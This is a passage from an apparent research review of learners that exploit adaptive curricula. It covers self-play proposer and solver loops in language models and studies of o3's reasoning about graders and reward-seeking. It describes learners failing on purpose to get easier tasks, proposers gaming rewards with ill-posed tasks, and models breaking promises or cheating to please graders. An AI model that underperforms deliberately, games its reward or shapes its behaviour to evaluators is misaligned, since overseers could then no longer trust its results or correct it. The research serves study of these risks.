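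The researchers also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in similar ones, and users who were interested in what they saw became more likely to return. A small network learned to predict clicks. Population-based training raised its accuracy faster, but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, population-based training produced more of this shift when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. The shift was built into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method affects how much of it occurs.

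Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner receives the benefit of its sacrifice. This brought cooperation down to nearly the ordinary level in most of the prisoner's dilemma runs and stopped the Q-learning failures completely. With only ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in the news simulation. The researchers think this is because the copies diverge, so the best behaviour in one is no longer the best in another.

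Krueger and colleagues did not test a curriculum generator, but a curriculum has the same structure, since a learner's results affect its later tasks. Suppose developers trained many learners under the second generator above, each with its own curriculum, and kept those with the best scores over the last 25 levels. Learners that failed often enough to stay on easy levels would tend to be kept, even if training never assigned credit across levels. Context swapping would give each learner the tasks chosen from another learner's results. That would remove a learner's own gain from failing, but the tasks would suit the wrong learner unless all the learners were at about the same stage.

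### Memory that learns to infer its source

A learner that could exploit the second generator would first have to discover its rule. Research on meta-learning, or learning to learn, suggests that a network with memory can acquire this ability from ordinary training. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why. Training repeats the following steps:

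1. Draw a task θ at random from a distribution P(θ), without telling the network which one it is.
2. Reset the network's memory.
3. Let the network predict a sequence of observations x₁, x₂, … from that task, one at a time.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total log loss.

Because the network cannot see θ, it has to make forecasts that do well on average over all the tasks that fit what it has seen. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian one:

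P(xₜ | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) · P(xₜ | θ, past)

For example, suppose each task is a coin with an unknown bias, and all biases are equally likely. After n tosses with h heads, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). A network that reaches the minimum loss must give this answer, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. It updates its estimate using its memory, while its weights stay fixed.

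Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked this on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could calculate the optimal solution. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal ones. To compare internal workings, the researchers trained a mapping from the memory states of one system to those of the other and tested whether the mapped states produced the right outputs. The Bayesian solution could substitute for the network, but the reverse did not always work. The networks kept more information than they needed, such as the order of the tosses when only the number of heads mattered. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates that the result requires a network that can express the Bayesian solution and training that fully converges.

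This theory can cover a generator that reacts to the learner if we treat a whole sequence of levels as a single episode and the generator's rule as the hidden task. Ortega and colleagues' equations for agents that act already let each observation depend on everything the agent has done. Training would require many such sequences under different generators, and the learner would need a memory that lasts from one level to the next.

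Suppose that half the sequences come from the second generator and half from a source that picks easy or hard levels by the toss of a coin. Every sequence opens with an easy level. The learner solves it and the next three, and after each success the following level is easy. The chance that it faces the second generator is now

1 / (1 + (1/2)⁴) ≈ 0.94

If training sums the learner's returns across levels, the learner should fail the fifth level on purpose. Doing so will probably let it avoid 20 hard levels, and at worst, if the levels come from a random source, it loses one success.

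Ortega and colleagues add that an agent must treat its own past actions as interventions, meaning choices that carry no evidence about the hidden task. In this example, the learner shouldn't take its deliberate failure as a sign that the level was hard. The generator receives only the score, so it cannot tell whether a failure was deliberate.

The learner can do all of this without attributing a goal to the generator. In a simple bandit, it can play optimally by remembering the number of successes and failures on each arm. For the second generator, it needs the length of its current run of successes and the number of hard levels left. A reaction model contains these counts. Attributing a goal might become useful if the training sequences came from many different rules that all served a few objectives, because the objectives would then be a shorter description of what the sequences had in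 common.

The theory also assumes that P(θ) stays fixed during training. Under an adaptive curriculum, P(θ) shifts with the learner, so the Bayesian solution that training approaches keeps changing. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) found that networks could match Bayesian predictors on sources that switch partway through a sequence, but those switches did not depend on the network's behavior. When the task distribution does depend on performance, training may not produce an accurate Bayesian predictor. Ortega and colleagues suggest making the distribution depend on performance to make a learner sensitive to risk, and *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that altered forms of meta-training produced agents sensitive to risk and ambiguity. A curriculum that concentrates on levels where the learner does badly could therefore make it too pessimistic, much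 as extra ice in training could make a driver too cautious.

Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can arise without developers setting it up, when a learner with limited memory trains on one long stream of data. The learner's memory must eventually return to an earlier state, and the stretches between returns act like separate training sequences from different sources. Ortega and colleagues warn that developers would have little control over what the learner picked up. The argument is purely theoretical, and it covers a data source that the learner's predictions don't affect, so it is only a hint of what a persistent memory might do in a curriculum.

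### Experiments with adaptive partners and curricula

The closest recent evidence that learners can exploit a system that adapts to them comes from a two-player game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks with memory to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In half the games, the co-player was another learning agent. In the other half, it followed a rule set by five randomly drawn probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents could work out which kind of co-player they had only from the moves.

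An agent trained only against the fixed rules learned to identify each one during the game and switch to the best response. The researchers then froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt through its memory, and the new one learned to exploit this by steering it into cooperating on terms that gave the new agent the larger share of the reward. When two such exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents trained on the full mixture also ended up cooperating. But if the researchers revealed the co-player's identity at the start, or removed the fixed rules from training, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

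The new agent's position resembles that of a learner facing an adaptive generator. Its partner changed in response to its behaviour, the change lasted into later rounds, and the new agent's training reward covered the whole game. The fixed co-players were reaction rules with no goals, so the first agent learned to infer a reaction model. The frozen agent behaved more like a system with an objective, but Weis and colleagues did not test whether the new agent represented that objective or only the pattern of the frozen agent's responses. A co-player also differs from a generator because it has its own payoffs and chooses moves rather than tasks.

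Some learners already combine a long memory with an automatic curriculum, but developers usually clear the memory or stop credit assignment before the next task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's AdA agent, which attempts the same task up to six times in a simulated three-dimensional world. It keeps its memory between attempts, so it can experiment first and improve later. One version of its curriculum, a modified Prioritized Level Replay, scores each task by the agent's last attempt only. A poor last attempt could therefore affect which tasks come back, but AdA cannot connect that attempt to later tasks because its memory resets whenever the task changes. Earlier work in the same family of worlds used population-based training, which AdA does not use. If that kind of selection used scores from each agent's own curriculum, it could reward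 agents for getting easy tasks, as described above.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) comes closer. The learner attempts one goal in a grid world for several consecutive episodes, together called a "lifetime", and its training maximises the discounted return over the whole lifetime. An adversarial network searches for goals that are hard for the learner. A second network predicts how often the learner will still fail in the last few episodes, and the system picks a goal of intermediate difficulty.

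The learner is not told its goal, so forecasting the generator's choice would be useful. If it has already tried the easiest possibilities without reward, it should expect a harder goal that is still within reach. Its weights could store most of this as a frequency model. The learner also has the memory and long-range credit assignment it would need to influence the generator's choices, but its return ends with the lifetime, before the generator picks another goal. If developers extended the return over several goals, failing in the last few episodes could increase the learner's return, because the system would record the goal as harder than it was. One failure would have little effect at first, since the predictor learns from a store of many recent goals.

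Curricula that measure skills separately from training could change how much reward a learner gives up to influence its future tasks. *DeliveryGym* (2026) trains an agent to plan simulated delivery shifts, tests it on 16 fixed tasks per skill, and chooses its later practice based on the weaknesses it finds. After 100 updates, the agent earned 18% more than with uniform sampling and 10% more than with a curriculum fixed to its initial weaknesses, so adapting to the learner helped. But if such tests carry no reward, the learner loses nothing by failing them. Under the second generator above, deliberate failure averaged 0.78 because the learner had to give up every fifth success. If separate, unrewarded tests decided when to promote it, a learner with credit across tasks could fail all the tests, solve easy levels indefinitely and average 0.95.

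## Language models that write and solve their own tasks

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on questions written by the same model or a copy of it. Papers on these systems call the generator the proposer and the learner the solver. The two usually start from the same weights and sometimes share them throughout training, so these solvers should be the learners most likely to have information about how their tasks are made.

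### How the loop works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a single model in both roles, with a different prompt for each. The tasks are about short Python programs, and each round has five steps:

1. As proposer, the model sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new program and an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program twice. The task counts as valid only if the program works and gives the same output both times.
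3. As solver, the model sees part of the task and supplies the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples.
4. The interpreter checks the answers. A correct answer earns the solver 1, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds.
5. A single update adjusts the shared weights for both roles.

The loop started from a single program that returned its input unchanged, and it used no human-written tasks. It raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9% to 39.1%, although all the training tasks were about code.

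*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that answers them, and optimises them separately. Each copy stays frozen while the other trains (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2026). The answer that the solver gives most often counts as correct, and no interpreter checks it. According to the *R-Zero* project page, three rounds raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 49.2 to 54.7. With an untrained proposer, the score reached 51.9, so about half of the gain did not depend on the proposer adapting. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) also found that solvers did worse when the proposer stayed frozen.

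The idea goes back to asymmetric self-play, a 2018 method that Zhao and colleagues cite as a precedent for their proposer's reward. One agent does something in a simulated world, and a second agent has to repeat or undo it. The first agent earns more reward if the second takes longer, but it has to act first, which helps keep the task feasible. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same safeguard for language models that work in simulated households and phone apps. Its proposer has to reach the goal itself before it can set the task.

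### Two proposer rewards and the traces they leave

Let s be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Two proposer rewards are in common use:

- One minus solve rate: 1 − s, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.
- Closeness to one half: 1 − 2|s − ½|.

Absolute Zero uses the first, and *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching, uses a rescaled version of it. *Explorer-Zero* includes the second in its proposer's reward. R-Zero also uses the second but replaces s with the share of attempts that give the solver's most common answer, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out.

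| Successes in 8 attempts | One minus solve rate | Closeness to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The first reward is highest at one success in eight, but a proposer that maximised it would set somewhat easier tasks, because a very hard task often produces no successes at all. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

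(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

where the second term removes the reward for tasks on which all eight attempts fail. This is highest at p ≈ 0.26. The expected value of the second reward is highest at p = 0.5.

An observer with a log of tasks and solve rates could therefore tell the two objectives apart. If one proposer sets tasks at p = 0.26 and the other at p = 0.5, each task gives about 1 nat of evidence, and five tasks would typically produce odds of more than 100 to 1. Real proposers would be harder to tell apart because their tasks vary in difficulty.

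While the number of attempts per task stays at 8, an observer who knows the objective predicts no better than one who simply expects tasks that the solver gets right a quarter of the time. If the developers raise the number to 32, the first reward's best solve rate falls to about 0.11, while the second's stays at 0.5. An observer who knew the reward could calculate this in advance, but one who had only tracked solve rates would have to wait for new data.

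The solver has less information than the observer. In *Explorer-Zero*, for example, it receives the task description and the environment's interface, but not the proposer's exploration or the states used to check its work. It also has no log of its other attempts, so any trace of the proposer's objective would have to be in its weights.

The proposer's response to the solver is visible in the training records. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver trains for ten steps on each set of questions, and its accuracy drops sharply whenever a new set arrives. The solver could not have learned how to answer harder questions just by expecting them. It also could not gain by deliberately failing so that later questions would be easier, because its reward covers only the current answer.

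### When proposer and solver share weights

In Absolute Zero, one network both writes and answers the questions. *Evolve on Graph* (2026) does the same with questions about databases of linked facts. The solver's network therefore contains information about how the tasks are made, but nothing so far shows that the solver uses it.

No published study appears to have compared shared and separate weights with everything else the same. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) keeps the weights separate and mentions sharing them only as an option it did not explore.

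Some indirect evidence suggests that models find their own questions easier. *Silencer* (2025) had language models write benchmarks and then take one another's. The models generally did better on their own, with an average bias of 0.103 on one type of task and 0.058 on the other. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in machine translation and traced part of it to each model's writing style. A model could benefit from a familiar style without inferring anything about the author's aims.

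Learning to write questions may also add little to the ability to answer them. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter proposer from an R-Zero loop on standard mathematics benchmarks, where it scored 38.8%, compared with 38.9% before training. This doesn't show whether the proposer would have had an advantage on its own questions.

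A solver's model of the proposer should help most when a question is ambiguous. Suppose a proposer writes, "A train leaves at 3 and arrives at 5. How long is the journey?" and the intended answer is 14 hours, from 3 in the morning to 5 in the afternoon. A solver that had learned the proposer's habits might choose 14 over 2. Researchers could give a solver many such questions, some from its own proposer and some from another, and count how often it chose the intended reading. They could then change the proposer's habits and check whether the solver's answers changed to match, which would help distinguish a model of the proposer from a shared tendency to read questions a certain way.

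### Collapse without a filter

Several studies from 2026 examine how these loops fail. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model as both the proposer, which wrote Python programs, and the solver, which predicted their output. They varied whether a filter removed programs that crashed or gave inconsistent outputs, whether the solver's reward came from the interpreter or from agreement among its own 16 answers, and whether the proposer's reward used the interpreter's output or the output the proposer claimed.

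They repeated the runs in a small invented language in which every valid expression has exactly one answer, a whole number. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Interpreter | 0.67 | 0.63 |
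| On | Agreement | Own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Interpreter | Own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter, even a solver rewarded only for agreement learned to predict outputs. Every Python run collapsed without it, for two different reasons.

When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its answers, it learned to give the same answer every time. If all 16 answers are "7", each earns the full reward whether or not 7 is right, so training no longer corrects wrong answers. Within about 200 steps in Python, the solver's answers agreed almost completely and its accuracy was almost zero. The solver had adapted to its own other answers, which required no knowledge of the proposer. The proposer affected only how quickly the collapse happened.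 It happened sooner when the proposer's reward used the interpreter, and Pu and colleagues think this is because the proposer then wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver could more easily settle on one answer.

When the solver's reward came from the interpreter, the proposer began to write programs whose output depended on random ordering, the display of decimals or side effects, and the solver could learn little from them. The proposer's reward probably encouraged this, since it received a higher reward for tasks that the solver failed, and unpredictable programs reliably make the solver fail. Such programs are impossible in the invented language, where the same solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy without a filter.

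Letting even a few invalid tasks through the filter can do damage before the usual tests show it. Pu and colleagues let 5% of the invalid Python programs through in a run where both rewards ignored the interpreter. Test accuracy barely fell, from 0.674 to 0.668, but on the training tasks the gap between agreement and accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. When they let 40% through, test accuracy was 0.004. With a perfect filter, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified for use late in training.

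### Proposers and solvers that share mistakes

A solver can also learn the proposer's errors. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Dr. Zero, where the proposer writes a question and answer from a document and the solver has to find the answer by searching. Suppose the proposer misreads a page and records that a bridge opened in 1931 instead of 1913. The solver trains on that answer and repeats it for a later question about the same bridge, and the loop counts this as a success because it matches the proposer's answer.

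Chen and colleagues ran the loop for three rounds with Qwen models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. They then had GPT-6 Astra check the saved answers against the documents. In the first round, the solver and proposer agreed on a wrong answer in 0.4% of cases for the smaller model and 0.3% for the larger. By the third round, these rates had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%.

To find the cause, the researchers took 3,000 saved questions with the proposer's answers and gave them to solvers with different training histories.

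| Solver answering the saved questions | Shared errors, 4B | Shared errors, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Solver from the ordinary loop | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Separate solver, trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Separate solver, with questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Separate solver, trained only on other documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Here the solver clearly adapted to the proposer by learning the proposer's wrong answers about particular documents. A separate solver learned the same errors, so learning them did not require a private signal like the one researchers suspected between PAIRED's adversary and antagonist.

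The last row is also evidence against the idea that the solver had learned how the proposer tends to go wrong. That solver had trained on many of the same proposer's questions, but none from the test documents. If it had learned the proposer's general patterns of error, it should have repeated them on new documents, and it almost never did. This experiment comes closer than any other study here to testing whether a solver has a model of the proposer, though it was not designed to do so.

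As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose scoring each question with a solver trained on other documents, while the main solver still trains on all the documents. When they reran the whole loop this way, shared errors in the third round fell to 3.0% and 3.7%. Average accuracy on seven search benchmarks rose from 40.0% to 48.8% for the smaller model and from 42.8% to 51.2% for the larger.

### Narrow questions and questions that only look hard

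Dineen and colleagues followed R-Zero loops for five rounds and found that the proposer settled on a few kinds of question. Most of the loss of variety came between the first and second rounds, even though R-Zero penalises near-duplicates within a batch. A standard measure of repeated wording hardly changed, because the proposer varied the words more than the underlying problem.

Over the same interval, the average share of solver attempts that gave the most common answer rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The proposer's reward is highest when this share is 0.5 and falls to zero above 0.7. An observer who relied on the stated objective would have expected much harder questions than the proposer wrote.

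To keep the proposer from reusing the same phrases, the researchers block a random part of its vocabulary, with a new selection for each batch. Blocking 25% raised the larger solver's average from 39.4% to 43.8%. The smaller solver averaged 38.3% without blocking, 36.5% with 25% blocked, and 39.3% with 15% blocked.

Dineen and colleagues tested the questions apart from the solver that had trained alongside the proposer. They took the last round's questions from the 8-billion-parameter loops, kept those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained new 4-billion-parameter models on them. Training on the ordinary loop's questions gave a score of 38.2%, and training on those from the loop with blocked vocabulary gave 41.3%. The new models had no history with either proposer, so the difference came from the questions. The ordinary loop's proposer had narrowed the range of questions it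 wrote. The original solver may also have grown used to that proposer's templates, which would help explain the rising agreement, but the study did not test this separately.

Ill-posed questions cause a different problem, because R-Zero's formula can reward them as highly as well-posed questions at the edge of the solver's ability. If four of the solver's eight attempts at the train question give 2 hours and four give 14, the proposer receives the maximum reward of 1.0. Dineen and colleagues note that disagreement among the solver's answers does not show which kind of question the solver was given.

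Wrong answers were a bigger problem than ill-posed questions in their loop, where the solver's reward depended on matching the proposer's answer. In the last round of the ordinary 8-billion-parameter runs, 510 questions had a suitable level of agreement. GPT-4.1-mini judged 465 of them to be well-posed but only 163 to have the right answer.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Skill Self-Play* that a proposer can earn reward with ill-posed tasks that only appear difficult. Their proposer receives the closeness reward only if the task passes a validity check. For most tasks, passing requires that the solver's most common answer match the proposer's. This requirement would reject the train question when the solver's answers tie, but it would accept a mistake that both models share. In this account, as in the Python runs with an interpreter, the proposer exploits a weakness in its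 reward, and the solver need not adapt to it.

### Rewarding the direction of learning

The proposer rewards described so far depend on how often the solver succeeds, so two tasks with the same solve rate get the same reward, even if only one teaches the solver something useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the proposer for tasks that move the solver's weights in a useful direction.

The method needs a set of reference problems that represent what the developers want the solver to learn. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed task with a verified solution, and g_ref the gradient of its loss on the reference problems. A small training step on the task, with learning rate η, reduces the reference loss by about η g·g_ref. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

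r = g·g_ref / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

Dividing by the lengths keeps a large gradient from earning a high reward for its size alone. For example, if g_ref is (1, 0), a task with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with g_ref, while a task with gradient (0.8, 0.6) has a dot product of 0.8. But the second gradient is closer to the direction of g_ref, so its cosine is higher, at 0.8 against 0.6. As in Absolute Zero, the reward applies only to tasks that the solver gets right some of the time.

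The first test used Absolute Zero's coding tasks and a 7-billion-parameter model with shared weights. The reference was a set of 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. The first two rows below are averages over three runs, and the last is a single run that used only the solver's reward.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% |
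| One minus solve rate | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| None | 55.0% | 48.0% |

The improvement in mathematics is uncertain because results under the new reward varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The new reward also takes more computation. At an equal budget of 69 GPU-hours, its lead was 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. In the last row, which is relevant to shared weights, rewarding the proposer for difficulty helped with coding but not with mathematics.

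With this reward, solve rates are no longer enough to infer the whole objective. If the solver gets each of two tasks right in two of eight attempts, both would have received a reward of 0.75 in Absolute Zero, but their rewards can now differ greatly. An observer would need the reference problems and the solver's current gradients to predict which task the proposer would favour, and the solver's prompt contains neither.

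A second test, on theorem proving with separate models, shows that the formula can reward tasks its designers did not want. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the gradient from that proof served as the reference. The proposer could match this gradient most reliably by setting the same theorem again. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were close copies, many of them identical except for the names. An observer could have predicted this from the exact reward, but not from knowing only that the designers wanted useful new theorems.

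Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much each proposal differed from the original kept the copying rate below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards. The solver then proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, and used 40% less computation. By iteration 150 it had proved 2,031 theorems, slightly more than the 2,010 proved with the difficulty reward.

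## Language models that reason about who set the task

A maze learner starts with random weights and no information about generators, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning after training on a large amount of text, much of it by people who set, take or mark tests. The text includes exam advice, papers about benchmarks and descriptions of reinforcement learning. The model therefore doesn't have to learn from its tasks that someone chose them for a reason. Its training text already supplies many possible reasons, and it can apply one to its first task.

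The generator may be separate from the grader, which scores the answer. Most of the evidence about language models concerns the grader.

### Practice written to correct a fault

Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a generator whose purpose is stated in ordinary words. Their method has four steps:

1. The learner attempts tasks in a target setting, such as customer service for an airline.
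2. A language model compares the failed attempts with the successful ones and lists the skills missing from the failures.
3. For each skill, a language model writes a program that produces practice tasks and scores the answers.
4. The learner practises each skill separately, with its own add-on weights, and a small network then learns when to use which set.

A skill makes the list if the learner lacks it much more often in failures than in successes:

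gap = (share of failures lacking the skill) − (share of successes lacking it)

The gap is the share of failures in which the skill was missing minus the share of successes in which it was missing, counting only attempts that needed the skill. A skill qualifies if the gap is at least 0.20 and the skill is missing from at least 10% of all failures. Checking the rules before acting qualified, because the learner had cancelled flights against the airline's policy. If the learner skipped this check in 60% of the relevant failures and 15% of the relevant successes, the gap would be 0.45.

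The model that writes the practice tasks receives descriptions of the skill, the learner's errors and correct behaviour, along with examples of failures. Its instructions also ask for tasks that the learner solves about 30% to 60% of the time, and explain why. The learner attempts each task several times and learns from differences in reward between attempts, so it learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same reward. With eight attempts and all-or-nothing rewards, this happens on 1% of tasks for a learner that succeeds 45% of the time, and on 66% for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

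The table gives results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on a customer-service benchmark.

| Method | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No further training | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on the target tasks | 37.8% |
| Missing skills described in the prompt | 39.6% |
| Practice on one skill | 40.3% |
| Practice on four skills | 48.2% |

The third row gives a rough idea of what a learner could gain by working out why its practice tasks existed, since it would then know its own weaknesses. Describing those weaknesses in the prompt, in wording refined by an automatic method, raised the pass rate by 6.7 points, while practising the corresponding skills raised it by 15.3 points.

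Knowing the purpose could also help the learner predict its practice tasks, but only at first. Suppose 5% of ordinary customers ask for something the rules forbid, but half of those in the practice environment do. When predicting whether the next practice request is forbidden, a learner that expects ordinary customers has an average log loss of 1.52 nats, while one that recognises the environment as practice in checking rules has a loss of 0.69. A model that only counts how often requests are forbidden would catch up within a few dozen tasks, because Kang and colleagues diagnose the learner once, before training, and then generate tasks from random seeds, so the learner's later results do not change which tasks it gets. Those results affect only which tasks change its weights, since training discards any task on which every attempt earned the same reward.

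### How often o3 reasoned about its graders

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so researchers can search it for the model's hypotheses about where a task came from. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI did this for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They examined part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training.

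Researchers have looked for "metagaming" in language models. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames if it reasons about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to fix a program might consider what hidden tests will check. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the tests, and whether or not it believes it is being evaluated.

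To count such reasoning, the researchers had an automated monitor judge whether each sampled chain of thought contained any. They then compared the share that did across several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The share rose both on hard engineering tasks and on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has a reason not to.

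The exact figures the researchers give for this rise cover only one kind of metagaming, in which the model reasons that it may be in a test of alignment. This reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment evaluations, although the run did not train on such tasks, and stayed at zero on engineering tasks. Counting also became harder as training went on because the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to graders, which the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice.

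Some tasks produced almost no metagaming. In a forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, the researchers mention very simple coding exercises, such as those in Mostly Basic Python Problems, and open questions in a single-turn chat. They also saw hardly any in a set of about 100 tasks where the user explicitly permits something that would otherwise look alarming, such as deleting a folder. The one exception asked for a realistic phishing email for a training course. As an informal rule, they imagine a model that has only seen tasks rewarded by outcome and ask when thinking about the grader would have helped it. It would rarely help on a very simple exercise, where the obvious answer usually passes.

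The model's incentives also mattered. When the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a high score would block its release, it reasoned more about the evaluation as training went on. This increase did not occur in a second version of the test, where a low score would block release.

More reasoning about oversight did not always change what the model did. In a test involving a survey about its desire for power, the model reasoned about oversight more and more, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

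The rest of o3's training, including safety training, raised the rate of metagaming in some tests and lowered it in others. The rate fell slightly on an impossible coding task, from 62.1% to 58.3%, and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test where a high score would block release. In a test about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet say whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight in that test or had only stopped writing that reasoning down. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says that some alignment training at least doubled awareness of being evaluated, so capabilities training is not the only source of that awareness.

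Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may mention a grader in its chain of thought without the grader affecting its answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their grader and measured how the models' behaviour changed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

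The researchers instilled the belief through further training on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simplest, but a capable model may recognise such a note as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example of a model responding to a preference stated in the prompt. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, a stray note said that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

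Each experiment used two copies of a model. For the first copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and that another party, such as the users, preferred the opposite. For the second copy, the preferences were the other way round. Each party's preference filled about 4,600 documents, none of which showed a model acting on it. If R is the share of answers written in style f, then

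gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(users prefer f, grader prefers the opposite)

For example, if the first copy uses the style in 80% of answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model follows the users' preference instead. The users' preference has to oppose the grader's because a model that learned only what the grader liked might infer that users liked it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers saw inferences of this kind in preliminary experiments.

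They applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, using three choices of coding style and 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap between the grader and each of the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) grew over training. The gaps between these three changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

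Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Share of runs with a broken promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
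| Grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

If the two beliefs were equally common, knowing which one a copy held would improve an observer's prediction of its choice by about 0.01 nats at the early checkpoint and about 0.35 nats at the late one.

The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version. The documents did not mention the cheats, which suggests the training had made the models more responsive to graders in general.

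Højmark and colleagues have several doubts about their measure. They had to revise the documents and the training recipe extensively, so a gap of zero on a new model might only mean that the setup had failed. Models that could state an instilled fact when asked did not always use it during a complex task. The extra training may also have changed more than the intended belief, and a more capable model might notice that its beliefs had been altered. Documents that made one party more believable than another could bias any single gap, but they would not explain a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks.

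As a check, the researchers trained three models with known preferences: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The gaps usually identified the party each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of the four evaluations.

Despite these doubts, the experiments show that text alone can give a model a belief about its grader that changes its behaviour on later tasks. The late checkpoint's drop from 87% to 9% came from reading, without any practice under a grader that had the described preferences. A maze learner would have to get the same information from its levels and rewards.

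### Do the transcripts show what the researchers say?

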